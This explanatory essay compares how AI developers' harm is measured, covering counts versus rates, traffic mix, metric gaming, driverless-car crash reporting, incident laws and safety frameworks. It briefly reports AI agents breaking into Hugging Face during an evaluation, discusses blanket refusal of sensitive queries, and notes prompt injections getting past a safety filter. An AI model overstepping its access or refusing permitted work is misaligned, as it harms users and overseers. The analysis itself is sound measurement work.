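| Which product is safer for my next question? | Each system's rate on questions like mine |
| How much harm do the two companies add to society? | Total harm, preferably as people harmed |
| Which company is more likely to cause a catastrophe? | The chance and size of its worst events |
| What would happen if users switched products? | The new system's rates on those users' questions |

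A crisis helpline planning its staffing needs the total number of harmful outputs rather than the rate. If 1% of those outputs led to a call, A would generate 20 calls a day and B would generate 2, even though A's rate is lower.

Catastrophes need separate figures because many small incidents don't add up to one. California's SB 53, as quoted in xAI's safety framework (2025), covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". Five thousand incidents that each injured one person would not meet that threshold. The result also depends on what counts as a single incident. If one fault seriously injured 40 people in each of two cities, the total of 80 would meet the threshold if counted as one incident, but not if counted as two.

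Two companies with the same rate of extremely serious failures can pose different risks of catastrophe, because the one with more traffic should expect more such failures. Rates per customer query also miss failures that happen before a product reaches customers, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

### What would happen if B's users moved to A?

B's 20 million daily queries now produce 200 harmful outputs, or 10 per million. A's crude rate is a fifth of that, 2 per million. If B's users moved to A and their queries produced harmful outputs at A's crude rate, there would be 40 a day, 160 fewer than now.

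But B's users would bring their own questions with them. Of their 20 million queries, 18 million are ordinary and 2 million are sensitive. A produces 1 harmful output per million ordinary queries and 101 per million sensitive ones, so the expected number is

18 × 1 + 2 × 101 = 220

The move would add 20 harmful outputs a day.

Crude rates produce a larger error when the traffic moves the other way, from A to B. By crude rates, moving A's billion queries to B would raise the daily number from 2,000 to 10,000. B's rates for each type give 990 × 0.5 + 10 × 95.5 = 1,450, which is 550 fewer than now. This assumes that B could handle fifty times its current traffic without its rates changing.

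Even the figure of 220 depends on how finely the queries are divided. The earlier example split sensitive queries into mild and severe cases. A produced 2 harmful outputs per million mild queries and 200 per million severe ones, and only a tenth of B's sensitive queries were severe. If B's users sent their sensitive queries to A, the 1.8 million mild ones would lead to 3.6 harmful outputs and the 200,000 severe ones would lead to 40.

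| Calculation for B's 20 million queries | Harmful outputs per day | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Users stay with B | 200 | None |
| Move to A, using A's crude rate | 40 | −160 |
| Move to A, using ordinary and sensitive rates | 220 | +20 |
| Move to A, using ordinary, mild and severe rates | about 62 | −138 |

The safest way to compare the two systems is to send a random sample of B's queries to A's system and count the failures. If A's system would lower the failure rate from 10 to about 3 per million, a trial with under 2 million queries in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 10 to 11 per million would take about 130 million queries in each group, or 13 days of B's entire traffic.

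Moving only some queries from B to A can prevent more harmful outputs than moving them all. The newer version of B produces 0.5 harmful outputs per million ordinary queries and 120 per million sensitive ones, for a total of 249 a day. Moving all queries to A would reduce that total to 220, while moving only the sensitive ones would reduce it to 211.

All these calculations treat the queries as fixed. If A refused a question that B would have answered, the user might rephrase it, give up or try a third company's product.

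### Improving a figure without preventing harm

Once a figure affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to improve the figure by the cheapest means available.

| What Developer A does | Effect on its published figures | Immediate effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 billion harmless queries a day | Rate falls from 2 to 1 per million | None |
| Splits into two equal companies | Each reports 1,000 harmful outputs instead of 2,000 | None |
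| Finds only half as many of its failures | Count and rate both halve | None |
| Blocks every sensitive query | Count falls to 990, rate to 1 per million | Depends on where the users go |

The harmless queries could be automatic, such as a phone app's request for a new greeting every time someone opens it. Standardising by type of query only partly corrects for such queries. If A counted the greetings as ordinary queries, its ordinary rate would fall from 1 to about 0.5 per million, and its standardised rate on the 95-to-5 mix would fall from 6.00 to about 5.5. A would have to report automatic queries separately to remove the effect.

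Splitting the company leaves the rate unchanged, and adding the two new companies' counts gives 2,000 again. A regulator could prevent companies from lowering their counts this way by requiring one count for each corporate group, or for each underlying model if separate companies run the same one.

Searching less for harmful answers is the most worrying method because it lowers both the reported count and the reported rate, and it saves money. An outside auditor could check for it by planting known harmful answers among the real ones. If the company's filter caught 80 of 100 planted answers, the auditor could estimate that it catches about 80% of harmful answers, provided the planted ones were no easier to spot than the real ones.

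Blocking sensitive queries prevents harm if the users give up. If they all took those queries to B instead, A would produce 1,010 fewer harmful outputs a day and B would produce 955 more, so the joint total would fall by only 55, from 2,200 to 2,145. B's rate would rise from 10 to 38.5 per million, making B look far more dangerous even though neither company had changed its model.

A safety score that also rewards useful answers discourages excessive blocking. On a biosecurity test by LatchBio, according to xAI, Grok 4.6 completed 64.8% of the routine tasks and turned down 59.2% of the red-team ones. The test combines the two shares using a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either share is low, so a model that refused everything would score zero.

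### Crash reports for driverless cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) gives the first results for vehicles that can drive themselves without human supervision. Twenty-five companies reported 130 crashes between July 2021 and mid-May 2022, with Waymo, Transdev and Cruise reporting the most.

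These figures can't show which company was safest, because companies didn't have to report how many vehicles they operated or how many miles those vehicles drove. NHTSA published the data with a warning that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". Also, some vehicles record crashes automatically and in detail, so their makers may learn about crashes that others would miss.

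The number of reports differed from the number of crashes because the vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of its driving system and its operator might each have to report the same crash, and each might file updates. NHTSA therefore called the total number of reports "not a meaningful safety metric".

The regulator has since reduced the duplication. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice from May, explains that several companies now need to report the same crash only if they have different information about it. The current rules also set a damage threshold for less serious crashes. The number of reports could therefore fall after these changes even if the number of crashes does not. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including those for driver-assistance systems, and expects about 445 of them to be updates to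 earlier reports.

In a public consultation before the notice, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to require each company's monthly mileage by location. IIHS had tried to compare driverless cars with human drivers. It excluded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest because they were milder than the crashes people usually report to the police. That leaves about 165 of every 1,000 unique records. Mileage alone would therefore not have made the comparison fair, because most of the recorded events had no counterpart in the human data.

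NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash reporting order. It described the reporting system as an early warning of defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said that adding mileage would change the system's focus and increase the burden on companies. Investigators can still ask for mileage when they follow up a crash. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so the question may come up again.

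NHTSA is right that finding a defect doesn't require a denominator. A single crash report about a prototype led to a recall of its software. The objection about the burden is weaker, at least for driverless cars. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report on them. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage statement, the work would take about 1,600 hours a year, compared with the 19,208 hours NHTSA estimates for the whole system. Companies whose customers own the cars might find mileage harder to collect.

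Companies know their own mileage, so they can compare crashes per mile themselves. If a company analysed 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, that would be much better evidence of safety than a count of crash reports. Counting only injury crashes would also leave out many of the minor bumps that IIHS had to exclude.

Comparing a driverless car company's crash rate with that of human drivers wouldn't show whether the company was safer than other driverless car companies, because that would require the other companies' crash counts and mileage on similar roads. The result would also depend on which human drivers the company treated as comparable. Deaths are harder to assess than injuries because they are rarer. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would still have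 a 7% chance of driving 270 million miles without one.

A lower rate also doesn't guarantee a lower total. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, driverless cars would still cause more injury crashes in total if they drove more than about 5.6 times the human miles they replaced. Past mileage can't rule out a future software fault that affects the whole fleet at once.

### Laws that produce incident counts

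AI developers face reporting duties similar to those NHTSA imposes. According to Wei and Heim, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require AI service providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators once it applies. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027.

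Each of these duties produces a count of incidents, not a rate. To calculate a rate, a regulator would have to obtain the number of queries or users separately. The counts may also not cover the same companies. If B earned less than $500 million a year, New York's rule would not require it to report, and a reader could wrongly infer from its lack of reports that it had no incidents. If a company reported one incident to both states, adding the states' totals would count that incident twice.

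The counts will probably also be small, since these laws cover only serious cases. Suppose A reported two incidents in a year and B reported none. If each incident were equally likely to happen at either company, one company would have both incidents half the time, so the gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. It would be even weaker if A had fifty times the traffic.

Ranking companies by the counts could also make the counts less complete. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems successfully combine learning from failures with punishing those responsible. A voluntary system meant for learning won't work if companies fear that a report will lead to a fine. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. A public ranking based on voluntary reports would create a similar problem, because the most open companies would look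 the worst.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks rarely limit either the number of harmful incidents or their rate. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, finds that the most common thresholds for biological risks concern capability, meaning what a model could help someone do. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute describes the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as mostly qualitative. Crossing a threshold triggers stronger safeguards, but the threshold doesn't measure how often a system causes harm.

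xAI was an exception. Its December 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry on an internal test. It also required them to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both limits are rates per test question, not per query in use.

The same limit could allow very different amounts of harm at two developers. Suppose developer A received 10,000 attempts a day to obtain dangerous information and developer B received 200. If real attempts resembled the test questions, a limit of 1 answer per 20 attempts would allow up to 500 answers a day at A but only 10 at B.

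The mix of test questions also affects whether a system meets such a limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that an input filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries, but 20% when the queries included a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to get past the safeguards. The filter's overall miss rate would exceed 1 in 20 if more than about 12% of the queries included an injection. The framework limited a different rate, since the model might still refuse some of the queries that the filter missed.

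xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 for ordinary harmful requests in chat and 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test in which models use tools to carry out tasks. A rate that rounds to 0.00 could be as high as 0.5%, or 5,000 per million.

The limit of 1 in 20 no longer applies, because the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June contains neither numerical limit. In it, the company promises to apply "risk acceptance criteria" and safety margins but gives no numbers for them. The footnotes cite the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which, as the Future of Life Institute notes, calls for signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds". The company now trades as SpaceXSI, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026).

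Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already criticized the old limit for not specifying what would happen if a model exceeded it. But even a weak numerical limit gave outsiders something to check, and the new framework gives them less.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes grades, which are neither counts nor rates. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

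The index includes rates from benchmarks and, for the first time, an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. That indicator does not measure exposure. It is one of nine indicators in the "current harms" area, which is one of six areas averaged to give the overall grade. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, incidents would make up about 2% of that reviewer's overall assessment.

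A company can do well on a safety test and badly in the index, because the index also assesses governance, openness and preparation for extreme risks. Alibaba Cloud's model scored 0.98 on HELM Safety, a group of five tests, slightly above OpenAI's 0.97 and Anthropic's 0.96. But Alibaba Cloud's overall grade in the index was a D-, partly because it has published no safety framework.

The institute says it relies mainly on public information and can't always distinguish poor practices from poor disclosure. The index is useful for comparing how companies manage and explain their risks, but not for determining which company's products harm the most people or have the lowest harm rate.

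### A specimen report for A and B

A useful public report would let readers calculate both the incident total and the harm rate, and check whether the two companies measured the same thing. The invented figures below cover 30 days.

| Item | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All products in the corporate group | All products in the corporate group |
| Safety standard | Shared standard, version 1 | Shared standard, version 1 |
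| Exposure | 30 billion queries | 600 million queries |
| Unit | One user query and its final answer, excluding automatic queries | Same |
| Traffic mix | 99% ordinary, 1% sensitive | 90% ordinary, 10% sensitive |
| Detection method | Automatic filter, then human review | Automatic filter, then human review |
| Estimated share of harmful outputs found | 80% | 60% |
| Harmful outputs found | 48,000 | 3,600 |
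| Estimated harmful outputs | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| 95% range, allowing for clustering | 45,000 to 75,000 | 4,500 to 7,500 |
| Crude rate per million queries | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary and sensitive rates per million | 1 and 101 | 0.5 and 95.5 |
| Standardised rate per million (95% ordinary, 5% sensitive) | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| Largest single event | 3,000 harmful outputs in one day after a faulty update | 480 harmful outputs in six days from one widely shared prompt |

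The estimated totals correct for failures that the companies missed. A found 48,000 harmful outputs, and dividing by 0.8 gives 60,000. Without this correction, the rates would appear to be 1.6 per million for A and 6 per million for B.

The ranges assume that each company's daily total has a standard deviation of about 70% of its average, and that one day's result doesn't affect the next. If every harmful output were independent, A's margin of error would be about 500 instead of 15,000. Neither range includes the uncertainty about what share of harmful outputs was found, which a full report should add.

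Both companies should also state how many people the largest event affected and how long it took to stop. One fault at A produced 3,000 harmful outputs in a single day. That was 5% of A's monthly total, but the same fault could have done far more damage on a busier day or in a more dangerous product.

These figures support the conclusions that A produced more harmful outputs and that B had the higher crude rate, since neither pair of ranges overlaps. They don't yet show that B's model is safer on the same questions. If the standardised rates have the same relative uncertainty as the totals, A's rate of 6.00 per million could be anywhere from 4.5 to 7.5 and B's rate of 5.25 from about 3.9 to 6.6, so these ranges overlap. If both rates stayed the same, it would take about seven months of such reports to distinguish the difference from chance.
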